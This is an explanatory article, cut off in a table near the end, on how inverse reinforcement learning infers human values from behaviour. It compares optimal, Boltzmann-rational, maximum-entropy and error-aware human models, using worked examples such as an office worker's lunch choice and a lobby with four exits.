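# Human Models in Value Inference: Fixed and Unspecified Human Policies

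## Why inferring values requires a model of the human

Value inference means working out what people want from what they do. A human model is an assumption about how a person with given values would behave. Machine learning researchers took up value inference because the usual way of giving a program a goal, writing down a score for it to maximise, easily goes wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best plan is to dump the same dirt out and clean it up again.

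Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, from behaviour. It is the main alternative to writing the reward function by hand. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, searching for behaviour that earns a high total score under a given reward function. Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists had worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and show that they have arrived at much the same mathematics.

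People can't observe one another's preferences directly, so they infer them from actions. But many different preferences could explain any one action. The psychology paper *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009) treats this inference as planning in reverse, in which the observer works out which desires and beliefs would have led someone to act as they did. To do this, the observer must assume something about how desires and beliefs lead to action.

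### States, actions, rewards and θ

Both fields describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and a table of probabilities for the next state given the present state and the action. "Markov" means that earlier states and actions don't affect these probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1.

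An office worker at noon can eat at the desk or walk to a café. Eating at the desk gives a reward of 2 immediately and ends lunch. Walking gives a reward of −1, followed one step later by a meal worth 5. With γ = 0.9, the meal is worth 4.5 at noon, so the trip is worth 3.5, more than eating at the desk. With γ = 0.5, the meal is worth 2.5 at noon, so the trip is worth only 1.5, and eating at the desk is better.

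A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It may be deterministic ("always walk") or random ("walk four days in five"). The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward, after discounting, of taking that action now and following a stated policy afterwards:

Q(state, action) = reward now + γ × expected Q-value of the next action

The Q-value depends on the stated policy. The trip's Q-value is 3.5 if the worker always buys the meal after reaching the café. If the worker sees the queue and gives up half the time, the meal's expected value drops to 2.5 and the trip's Q-value drops to −1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 1.25, which is lower than the Q-value of staying at the desk.

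The reward parameter θ stands for whatever the learner, the program doing the inferring, does not know about the person's rewards. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a person prefers paperclips to staples, and making p paperclips and q staples earns a reward of θp + (1 − θ)q. In the lunch example, θ could be how much the café meal is worth to the person.

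Suppose the learner sees the worker set off for the café. If the worker always takes the better action and has γ = 0.9, the meal must be worth more than about 3.3. If γ = 0.5, it must be worth more than 6. The learner saw the same walk in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about the worker.

### The human model and Bayes' rule

A human model is a full statement of such assumptions. It takes values as input and returns a policy, written π^H(action | state, θ), which gives the probability that a person with values θ would take this action in this state. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it a behavioural model. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, call it a planner, since it turns a goal into a plan. Misspecification is any difference between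 the human model and the process that actually produced the behaviour. Skalse and Abate expect some misspecification always to remain, except perhaps in narrow domains.

The simplest human model says that people are optimal: they always take the action with the highest Q-value. It has an awkward consequence. Apart from ties, an optimal person does the same thing every time in the same state, so a single lapse has probability zero under the model, and no likelihood calculation survives that. Most work therefore uses a softer assumption, the Boltzmann-rational human, who picks better actions more often:

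π^H(action | state, θ) = exp(β × Q-value of the action) ÷ sum of exp(β × Q-value) over all available actions

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0, every action is equally likely regardless of its Q-value. As β grows, the probability of picking the best action approaches 1, and the person becomes optimal. A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worse action. With two actions, only the difference between their Q-values matters, and the odds of picking the first over the second are exp(β × (Q₁ − Q₂)).

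Researchers interpret this formula in different ways. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat β as the learner's confidence in the person's ability to choose well, so a low-valued choice is a mistake. Economists in the tradition Rawat and Rust describe assume that the person always chooses optimally, but that the choice looks partly random to an outsider who can't see all the reasons for it (today the café smells good). If those unseen reasons follow a particular bell-like distribution, the result is the same formula, with β equal to one over their spread. The mathematics doesn't determine which interpretation is right, but a machine designed to correct people's mistakes would need to know.

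Choices alone also cannot separate β from the size of the rewards, because the formula multiplies the two. A reward gap of 1 with β = 1 produces the same choices as a gap of 0.5 with β = 2. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general version for a family of noisily optimal policies, in which a person whose noise level differs from the assumed one looks like a person with rescaled rewards. This kind of error preserves the order of the person's preferences, but getting the sign of β wrong reverses it.

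The human model enters the inference through Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(θ | behaviour) is proportional to P(behaviour | θ) × P(θ)

The last term, the prior, is what the learner believed about the person's values beforehand. The term on the left, the posterior, is what it should believe afterwards. The middle term is the human model. For a series of observed choices, it is the product of π^H(action | state, θ) over all of them, provided the person's policy stays the same throughout. Ramachandran and Amir state that condition and also assume that the person is trying to earn reward, not experimenting to see what happens.

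### One choice, four conclusions

Suppose someone picks A over B, and the learner has two hypotheses about what they value. Under θ1, A is worth 1 to this person and B is worth 0; under θ2, these values are reversed. The prior gives each hypothesis probability 1/2. The problem has a single step, so each option's Q-value equals its worth.

A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks A with probability e ÷ (e + 1), about 0.73, under θ1 and 1 ÷ (e + 1), about 0.27, under θ2. With an even prior, the posterior for θ1 is 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.27) = 0.73. The same calculation gives the posteriors for the other human models.

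| Human model | Chance of picking A if θ1 is true | Chance of picking A if θ2 is true | Posterior for θ1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Random choice (β = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Boltzmann, β = −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The data are the same in every row. A negative β can describe a real person, such as someone who has mixed up the labels on two jars and so reaches for the one they do not want.

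More data of the same kind does not settle the matter. If the person picks A ten times in a row, a learner that assumes β = 1 becomes all but certain of θ1, while a learner that assumes β = −1 gives θ1 a chance of about 1 in 22,000. The ten choices are evidence against the random chooser, who would rarely be so consistent, but they can't distinguish β = 1 from β = −1. A person with values θ1 and β = 1 chooses A with the same probability each time as a person with values θ2 and β = −1. A learner that assumes the wrong one of these two models therefore becomes more confident in the wrong values with each observation.

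Real errors are more complicated than a flipped sign. In a 2017 essay on misspecified models in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café without knowing it has closed. A learner that assumes people know the relevant facts will infer that this person wanted something else, such as a walk.

Steinhardt and Evans also worked through a case of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working has a utility of -1, finishing earns her an unknown reward, and finishing early is very slightly better. She waits until the last day, although a fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never. They ran Bayesian inference on her choices with two human models. The first treated her as optimal apart from random noise, and after six days of waiting it gave a very high probability that she did not care about the task. When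 she finished it, the estimate only returned to roughly where it had started, because under this model all her behavior was now best explained by noise. The second model allowed that Alice might give too much weight to the present, and under it the probability that she did not care never became high.

### Imitating people and learning what they want

How much a wrong human model matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. Ng and Russell originally proposed IRL both for acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert and for finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is pursuing. Skalse and Abate similarly distinguish imitation from learning preferences. In imitation, the learned reward need not match the demonstrator's real intentions as long as it helps the machine copy the behaviour, whereas matching those intentions is the goal of learning preferences.

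In the A-or-B case, a learner that wrongly assumes β = −1 infers that the person prefers B, but still correctly predicts that the person will keep picking A. The mistake does no harm if the learner only has to copy the person, because it picks A as often as the person does. But if it shops for the person, it buys B even though the person prefers A.

Accurate predictions of a person's actions are weak evidence that a system has inferred their values correctly. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action on 99 of the 100 days.

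A reward function can fit observed behaviour perfectly and still fail to predict what a person will do when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust show that setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability always reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. Suppose the office worker has γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and walks to the café 82 per cent of the time. The artificial reward for walking is then high, as if the worker valued the walk itself. This reward predicts the worker's behaviour correctly as long as the café stays open. If the café closes and the worker knows it, the true rewards imply that the worker will set out only about 5 per cent of the time, but the artificial reward still implies 82 per cent.

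So an imitator can have the wrong values and still succeed only while circumstances stay the same, and much of the interest in rewards comes from cases where circumstances change. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) say the reason to infer a reward instead of cloning the human policy is that nobody knows beforehand what environment the machine will have to act in. Economists also need to predict behavior in new circumstances. Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and the rate has varied too little for past data to show the effect of a cut. The economists whose work Rawat and Rust cite had to estimate what Danish drivers want from a car before they could calculate what the drivers would do under a lower tax.

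The other reason to infer a person's true values is to do better than the person. Paul Christiano argued in a 2015 essay that the usual rule of machine learning, that a more accurate model is better, fails for this goal, because a perfectly accurate model of human behaviour reproduces the person's mistakes too. To do better, a machine needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and it can get this information only from the human model. Christiano thought the problem was unsolved even for a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation.

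### Four ways to treat the human policy

A designer can fix the human policy in advance by specifying π^H in the problem statement. The policy may be optimal, Boltzmann, or biased in some stated way, but it does not depend on what the machine plans to do. In route-finding, for example, the designer assumes that travellers mostly take routes that suit them, and infers from their choices how they trade time against hills or scenery. Rawat and Rust describe the largest published application they know of, in which a team used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route preference function with 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. That is probably good enough for recommending routes, whether or not the fitted weights match any traveller's reasons.

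The designer can also leave the human policy open and solve for it. The designer then specifies what the human and the machine want and know, and the solution gives the behaviour of both. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined, works this way. In their example, someone making coffee alone does it as fast as possible, while someone with a robot to train explains the steps and shows it where the spare coffee is, which is slower today but more useful later. A model that assumes the human always makes coffee efficiently excludes this kind of teaching.

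Alternatively, the algorithm can take the human policy as a parameter. The designer supplies any π^H, and the same procedure computes what to infer and how to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues come close to this view when they observe that many IRL algorithms amount to tracking θ for a best response (the most rewarding reply) to one human policy or another. In a film recommender, for example, the designer might plug in a Boltzmann-rational viewer for a subscriber with settled tastes. A new subscriber may still be sampling genres to find out what they like, so the designer would plug in a viewer who is still learning, and the rest of the program could stay the same. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) raise this second case against the standard assumption of near-optimal choice.

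The remaining possibility is to learn the human policy from data. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner with a fixed near-optimal model cannot determine whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A learner with the wrong bias built in may do worse. For example, if it attributes the episode to a taste for short-term pleasures, it may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. But an assistant that had already watched the student on other tasks whose goals it knew could learn how far the student's plans fall short of those goals, and apply the correction to the paper. Without known goals, or some assumption in their place, the student's behaviour would fit equally well a person who pursues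 a goal competently and one who pursues the opposite goal and always fails.

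## Fixed models of a near-optimal human and their algorithms

Most IRL algorithms use a fixed model of the human policy, which they assume is optimal or close to it. Skalse and Abate list three such models as the most common: the person is optimal, is Boltzmann-rational, or maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably (maximum causal entropy). Each model leads to its own algorithm, and the algorithms for the last two can infer different values from the same behaviour.

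### The optimal human

Suppose a learner knows someone's whole policy and assumes it is optimal. In every state, the action the person takes must then have a Q-value at least as high as that of any other action. Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* show how this leads to the condition at the centre of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. If rewards depend only on the state, then the value of each state is a weighted sum of rewards R, where the weights are the discounted numbers of visits the person can expect to make to each state. Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and P_a the table for someone who always takes action a. In matrix form:

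values = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R

The person has no reason to switch to action a for one step unless it leads to better states on average, so the policy is optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a

This gives one inequality for each state and each action the person does not choose there. R is the only unknown in each inequality, so the constraints are linear in the rewards.

Far too many reward functions satisfy these constraints. For the office worker with γ = 0.9, who walks to the café, the only constraint is w + 0.9m ≥ d, where d, w and m are the unknown rewards of the desk lunch, the walk and the meal. (These rewards belong to actions, but the logic is the same.) The true values of 2, −1 and 5 satisfy it. A reward of −5 for the desk and 0 for everything else also satisfies it, and describes someone who can't stand the desk. Even a reward of zero everywhere satisfies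 it, because all policies then earn the same total, which makes every policy optimal, including the observed one.

Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose the reward function that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. Their linear programme maximises the total gap in value, over all states, between the observed action and the next-best one, minus a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards. It also caps the size of each reward. With a cap of 1 and no penalty, the programme sets w = 1, m = 1 and d = −1 in the lunch example. With λ = 0.95 it sets m to 0, so the worker appears to love walking, hate the desk and be indifferent to food. With λ above 1 it sets all three rewards to 0. The programme reproduces the worker's walk for any λ below 1, but it gives two of the three rewards the wrong sign.

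A more recent line of work keeps the whole set of acceptable rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends it to several imperfect demonstrators. The designer declares an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of optimal. In the lunch example, a limit of 1 would loosen the constraint to w + 0.9m ≥ d − 1. The algorithm keeps only rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's constraints, so adding demonstrators can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues call the approach model-free because it needs no probabilities of mistakes, but the limits are still assumptions about people, and a limit set too low can exclude the true reward. Some degenerate solutions also remain, because requiring the rewards to add up to 1 excludes the zero reward but not a reward that is the same everywhere.

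### Matching the expert without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the ambiguity by giving up on recovering the true reward. Their example was driving, which they could do competently without being able to write down a reward function for it. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. The expected reward of a policy is then

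value = w · μ(policy)

where w is the list of unknown weights and μ lists the expected discounted total of each feature. If a machine's feature totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, its value lies within ε of the expert's too, for any weights of length at most 1. The machine never has to know which weights are right.

To find such a policy, the algorithm alternates between guessing rewards and planning:

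1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list and repeat from step 2.

Abbeel and Ng proved that with k features the loop ends after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than k. The loop produces a list of policies, and the machine may have to mix them by picking one at random at the start of each run. For example, if a driver spends half of every trip in the middle lane, the machine can match this by spending half of its trips entirely in that lane and the rest outside it. Both spend the same total time in the lane, but an observer could easily tell them apart.

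Even if the expert is not optimal, the machine is guaranteed to do about as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, whatever that reward is. A mixture that matches a mediocre driver's totals will therefore be about equally mediocre. This is imitation in the sense of the previous section. The algorithm uses the weights it finds along the way to find the next policy, and Abbeel and Ng state that these weights may not be the expert's.

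Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich returned to a single reward function in 2006 with maximum margin planning, which requires the demonstrated path to beat every alternative by a margin. The margin is larger for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. As Oh writes it, the optimisation looks for the smallest weights that achieve this and adds a penalty for each violation. All-zero weights produce no margin, so they incur the full penalty. But the method works poorly when no reward function makes the demonstrated path clearly better than all the others. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out that this happens often, either because the demonstrator is imperfect or because the learner's description of the world leaves out something the demonstrator was responding to. Probabilistic models handle such cases by treating imperfect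 choices as unlikely instead of impossible.

### The Boltzmann-rational human

Ramachandran and Amir built their algorithm on the Boltzmann formula. Their Q-value, written Q*, is the total reward for taking an action now and behaving optimally afterward. This is slightly odd as psychology, because the worker may choose badly at noon but values the trip to the café as if every later choice will be optimal.

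Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(R | choices) is proportional to P(R) × product over choices of [exp(β × Q* of the chosen action) ÷ sum of exp(β × Q*) over all available actions]

The learner ends up with a probability for every reward function, so it doesn't need a margin rule to pick one. The prior carries information about the problem. If most states probably have negligible reward, a prior that peaks sharply at zero is suitable. In a dungeon game, where neighbouring states tend to have similar values, the prior can link their rewards. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that when the expert is optimal and the whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's older algorithm returns the most probable reward under a sharply peaked prior. The algorithm's penalty on large rewards corresponds to that prior.

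Ramachandran and Amir's published formula is wrong because it drops the denominators as a constant, even though they depend on the rewards. Suppose a person picks A over B once, with β = 1. The full formula gives this choice probability 0.73 if A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, but only 0.5 if both are worth 2. Without the denominators, the two hypotheses get scores of e and e², so the learner favours the hypothesis that the person likes both options equally over the hypothesis that they prefer A. Restoring the denominators takes little extra computation, since the algorithm already computes the Q-values of all the actions.

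This posterior's average is too hard to compute directly except in small problems, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it with PolicyWalk, a sampler that takes a random walk through the space of reward functions. It starts at a random reward function with the optimal policy for that reward. At each step it proposes a small change to one reward and recomputes the Q-values. If some action now beats the one in the current policy, it updates the policy, which usually takes only a few iterations because the reward has barely changed. It always moves to the new reward function if the posterior is higher there, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. In the long run the walk visits each region of reward functions in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the reward functions visited estimates the posterior's average.

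This average is also what a machine should plan with. For any fixed policy, total reward is a weighted sum of the individual rewards, so its expected value depends only on their averages. If the café meal is equally likely to be worth 2 or 6, a machine choosing lunch for the worker should treat it as worth 4. The trip is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6, better than the desk. (This holds if the machine will learn nothing more before it acts. If it could ask first, the spread of possibilities would matter too.)

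Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated expert was a learning program that they stopped before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned slightly too few steps ahead. Neither expert followed the Boltzmann formula, but the method still came closer to the true rewards and produced better policies than Ng and Russell's algorithm. In these tests, the Boltzmann model tolerated two mild kinds of imperfection, in experts that were still trying to earn the reward and came close to optimal.

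Later samplers changed the order of the calculation. Getting from rewards to Q-values means solving a planning problem, whereas the reverse direction needs only a subtraction:

reward = Q*(state, action) − γ × expected highest Q* in the next state

In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) therefore run the random walk over Q-values and then compute the rewards from them. Their sampler, ValueWalk, can also compute the gradient of the posterior, which lets it take longer, better-directed steps.

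### The maximum entropy human

Ziebart and colleagues started from a gap in Abbeel and Ng's method. Many mixtures of behaviour have the same feature totals, and nothing in the method says which one to choose. The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, gives an answer. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and the principle says to choose the most spread-out distribution that agrees with the data, because any other would build in preferences that the data don't support. For a person moving through a world without chance events, this leads to

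P(path) is proportional to exp(θ · f)

where f counts the features along the path and θ holds their weights. Paths with equal total rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e. The formula resembles the Boltzmann one, but here whole paths compete with one another, while in Ramachandran and Amir's model actions compete within a state.

Chance events complicate this. The 2008 paper handled them with an approximation that multiplies each path's weight by the probability of the chance outcomes along it. Suppose someone can take a sure reward of 0.5 or toss a fair coin for 2 or −2, which is worth 0 on average. The coin's two outcomes have a combined weight of 0.5e² + 0.5e⁻² ≈ 3.76, and the sure reward has a weight of e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, so the formula predicts that the person gambles 70 per cent of the time. The approximation gives too much weight to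 lucky paths, as if the person could partly choose how the coin lands.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed the problem by letting each choice depend only on what the person has seen by then. Under the resulting model, the person gambles 38 per cent of the time. An equivalent description is that the person maximises expected reward plus 1/β times the entropy of each choice. The solution satisfies the soft Bellman equations:

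Q(state, action) = reward + γ × expected V(next state)

V(state) = (1/β) × ln(sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions)

π(action | state) = exp(β × (Q(state, action) − V(state)))

The second equation is the "soft" part. If the human behaved optimally, V would be the highest Q-value, which Ramachandran and Amir use for everything after the present choice. The soft V is always at least that high, and it rises with the number of good options. For example, three actions with a Q-value of 1 each give V = 1 + (ln 3)/β.

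*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that the same equations follow from the economists' reading, in which choices look random only because the observer can't see all the reasons for them. On this reading, the extra (ln 3)/β is a real benefit, since someone with three doors to choose from is more likely to find one that suits them today.

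Fitting the model to data means adjusting θ until the observed paths are as probable as possible. With β = 1 and no chance events, the log-probability of a path is θ · f − ln Z, where Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all paths. Differentiating ln Z gives the average feature counts under the model, so the slope to follow is

gradient = observed feature counts − expected feature counts

If drivers use motorways more than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. At the optimum, the model's expected feature counts equal the demonstrator's, as Abbeel and Ng wanted, and a single stochastic policy achieves this. When the environment is deterministic, the objective has no local optima that fall short of the global one, so gradient ascent leads to the best fit.

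The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues don't list them. A backward pass starts at the possible end states and computes the total weight of all the paths leading on from each state. An action's probability is the share of its state's weight that belongs to paths beginning with that action. A forward pass then uses these probabilities, from the start onward, to compute how often the person is expected to visit each state, which gives the expected feature counts.

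They applied this to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The model used 22 features, such as road type and left turns, to predict routes for 7,403 trips it had not trained on. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 77.3 per cent for the Boltzmann model, 75.3 per cent for maximum margin planning, and 72.4 per cent for a rule of taking the fastest route. The two soft models therefore differed by 1.5 percentage points. These figures don't measure whether either set of weights matched what the drivers cared about.

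### Four exits

The two soft models make different predictions when one choice leads to more options than another. Suppose a person in a lobby can go left, to a single exit worth 1, or right, to a hall with three exits worth 1 each. There is no discounting, and β = 1.

Under the Boltzmann model, both directions have a Q-value of 1 because the best exit on either side is worth 1, so the person goes right half the time. The entropy model assigns a probability of 25 per cent to each of the four equally valuable paths. Three of them lead right, so the person goes right 75 per cent of the time. The soft Bellman equations give the same answer, because the hall is worth 1 + ln 3 (about 2.1), which is ln 3 more than the left side, and this difference makes the odds of going right three to one.

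When inferring values from behaviour, a Boltzmann learner that observes someone going right 75 per cent of the time can explain it only by a difference in worth, so it infers that the right-hand exits are worth ln 3, about 1.1, more than the left-hand one. An entropy learner that observes an even split makes the opposite error. Given that the left exit is worth 1, it infers that the right-hand exits are worth about −0.1 each.

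This kind of error causes harm when circumstances change. Suppose the left exit is really worth 1.5 and the person follows the entropy model. The person still goes right about 65 per cent of the time because there are three doors on that side, and the Boltzmann learner infers that each right-hand exit is worth about 0.6 more than the left one. If two of the three doors are then locked, the person does better by going left, but a machine that uses the learner's estimate goes right.

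Ziebart and colleagues argue against the Boltzmann model with an example in which three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The Boltzmann model gives the separate route a probability of 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, and these probabilities can change on the return journey. The entropy model gives each route a probability of one third in both directions. Ziebart and colleagues also object that the policy with the highest reward may not be the most probable one in a Boltzmann model.

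But the entropy model also has a weakness, because its predictions depend on what the designer counts as an option. If a builder replaces one of the hall's three doors with two identical doors, the predicted share going right rises from 75 to 80 per cent, although nothing of value has changed. In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues compared each route only with a fixed set of reasonably good ones, which kept the computation fast and limited driving in circles. This was sensible, but it still meant deciding which alternatives count. The Boltzmann model has the same problem. If all four exits open directly off the lobby, both models give each one 25 per cent.

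When the person is more reliable (higher β), the error in the inferred rewards shrinks, but the difference in predictions remains. The entropy model predicts that people go right 75 per cent of the time when all four exits are equally good, whatever the value of β. The Boltzmann learner overestimates the relative reward of the right-hand exits by (ln 3)/β, which is only 0.11 at β = 10.

### Rewards that no amount of data can separate

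Even a learner with the correct human model and unlimited data can't always find the true rewards. Suppose a person gets a reward of −1 for walking to a café counter, where they can eat for a reward of 5 or leave hungry for 0. Now add 9 to the reward for walking there and subtract 10 from the reward for everything done at the counter, so that walking gives 8, eating −5 and leaving −10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, walking there and eating is still worth 8 − 4.5 = 3.5, and eating still beats leaving by 5. Under all three models, the person behaves the same with either set of rewards, so the learner can't tell whether they put up with the walk to get the meal or love the walk and put up with the meal.

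The general method, called potential shaping, is to choose any number Φ for each state and add γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward of every step. Each gain at one step cancels against a loss at the next, so the comparison between actions never changes. Once β is fixed, the soft models preserve how much better one action is than another, whereas the optimal model constrains only which actions are best.

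In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) describe every reward function that leads to a given policy under the entropy model. They also show that observing the same person with the same rewards under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the rewards up to a constant. In the lunch example with γ = 0.5, the original rewards make the trip worth 1.5, less than the desk lunch, while the altered ones make it worth 5.5. Someone who stays at the desk at this discount factor therefore probably has the original rewards.

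This ambiguity is often harmless. *Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under all the equivalent reward functions, as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same.

### Classification, then regression

The same paper turns entropy-based IRL into two standard machine learning tasks. Older methods guess a reward, solve for the behaviour, compare it with the data and adjust the guess. The paper's algorithm, GenPQR, first estimates the person's policy by learning to predict the action from the state, which is a classification problem. The logarithm of the estimated action probabilities is the artificial reward that Rawat and Rust describe. It differs from the true reward by potential shaping, and one extra fact per state determines which shaping to apply.

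That fact can be the reward of one reference action in each state, which the literature calls an anchor. Suppose the worker has γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and the learner knows that eating at the desk has reward 2 and leaving the café hungry has reward 0. Otherwise, the learner observes only how often the worker takes each action. For every action, it takes the logarithm of the action's probability and subtracts the anchor's reward in that state. It then adds the discounted sum of the same difference over all later steps, assuming the worker takes the anchor action from then on. The action's reward is the resulting total minus the anchor's total, plus the anchor's reward.

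| Action | Observed probability | Log-probability minus anchor reward | Total including what follows | Recovered reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eat at desk (anchor) | 0.182 | −3.71 | −3.71 | 2 |
| Walk to café | 0.818 | −2.20 | −6.71 | −1 |
| Leave café hungry (anchor) | 0.007 | −5.01 | −5.01 | 0 |
| Buy the meal | 0.993 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 5 |

The last column contains the true rewards. In a larger problem the learner can't compute the totals directly, so it estimates them by repeated regression, a standard method for judging how well a policy will do.

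The table also shows that the method is fragile when an action is rare. The meal's reward depends on the logarithm of the probability that the worker leaves hungry, which is 0.007, or about once in 150 visits. A learner with 100 visits may never see it happen. The paper's error bound also grows as the rarest actions become rarer, so a person who is almost perfectly reliable is the hardest to learn from.

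In simulations, GenPQR did better than DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies more heavily on seeing the anchor action. With 40 actions and 2,500 recorded sequences, DeepPQR's mean squared error in the rewards rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. In another test, the researchers replaced the anchor with a second dataset of outcomes without actions. With 5,000 such records, the error fell to 0.21, about half of GenPQR's error with an anchor.

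Better estimation can't reveal that the human model is wrong, because any policy that gives every action some probability fits the entropy model perfectly under some reward function. The even split between left and right in the lobby was one such policy. GenPQR will return a reward even for a person who doesn't follow the model, and according to the paper, this reward need not be the one the person has.

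Kim and colleagues found a different weakness when there are several imperfect demonstrators. A likelihood-based method pools everyone's behaviour, so it tends to assign high rewards to whatever people do often. They constructed data sets from which their proposed constraints would recover the right set of rewards to any desired accuracy. On the same data, the entropy method estimated rewards under which truly optimal behaviour scored worse than the best by at least a fixed amount, even though the method was given each demonstrator's reliability.

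### Inference as half of a best response

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that many of these algorithms can be seen as computing a best response to a fixed human policy. Once the designer fixes π^H, the person becomes part of the machine's environment, a source of actions with known probabilities. The only unknown is θ, which the machine can treat as a hidden part of the state of the world. The machine updates its belief about θ after each human action, and its best response is the plan with the highest expected reward under that belief. On this view, IRL is the first half of this computation, state estimation, and the algorithms differ mainly in which human policy they respond to.

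Their office-supplies example shows both halves. The person can make two items, and the robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely at first, and the person makes two paperclips. An optimal person acting alone would do this only if θ is at least 0.5, so the robot now believes θ lies between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. Ninety paperclips are then worth 67.5 on average, while a mixed batch is worth 50 whatever θ is, so the robot makes paperclips.

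In these terms, Ng and Russell's inequalities give the values of θ that are possible if the person is optimal. The Boltzmann and entropy models replace this sharp boundary with probabilities. The margin methods fit less well because they pick one reward function, whereas a best response would plan with the average. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't depend on any belief about the weights.

Fixing the policy has two practical advantages. It gives every observed action a definite probability for each θ, which Bayes' rule needs as its likelihood. It also leaves the machine with a single-agent decision problem, in which it needs to track only the state of the world and its belief about θ. Known algorithms that solve for both players' policies in a general cooperative game with private information take doubly exponential time. Planning over beliefs is still difficult, and most of the methods above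 avoid it by having the machine observe first and then act without learning anything more. It is then enough to plan for the average reward under the machine's belief about θ.

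## Fixed models of human error and their algorithms

The Boltzmann and entropy models treat mistakes as noise, so a person who makes the same mistake every day looks like a person who wants the result. A designer who knows what kind of planning mistake to expect can instead build it into the human model, while still fixing the human policy in advance.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, build such models by changing one part at a time of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state to an optimal person:

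V(state) = highest expected value, over all actions, of reward + γ × V(next state)

| Part of the equation | Human error | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking the highest value | Random slips | Average the values, weighting each by exp(β × value) |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescale |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Illusion of control | Raise each probability to the power n and rescale |
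| Reward | Loss aversion, insensitivity to scale | Use log(1 + gain) for gains and −c × log(1 + loss) for losses |
| Adding present and future | Caring only about the best moment | Take a maximum instead of a sum |
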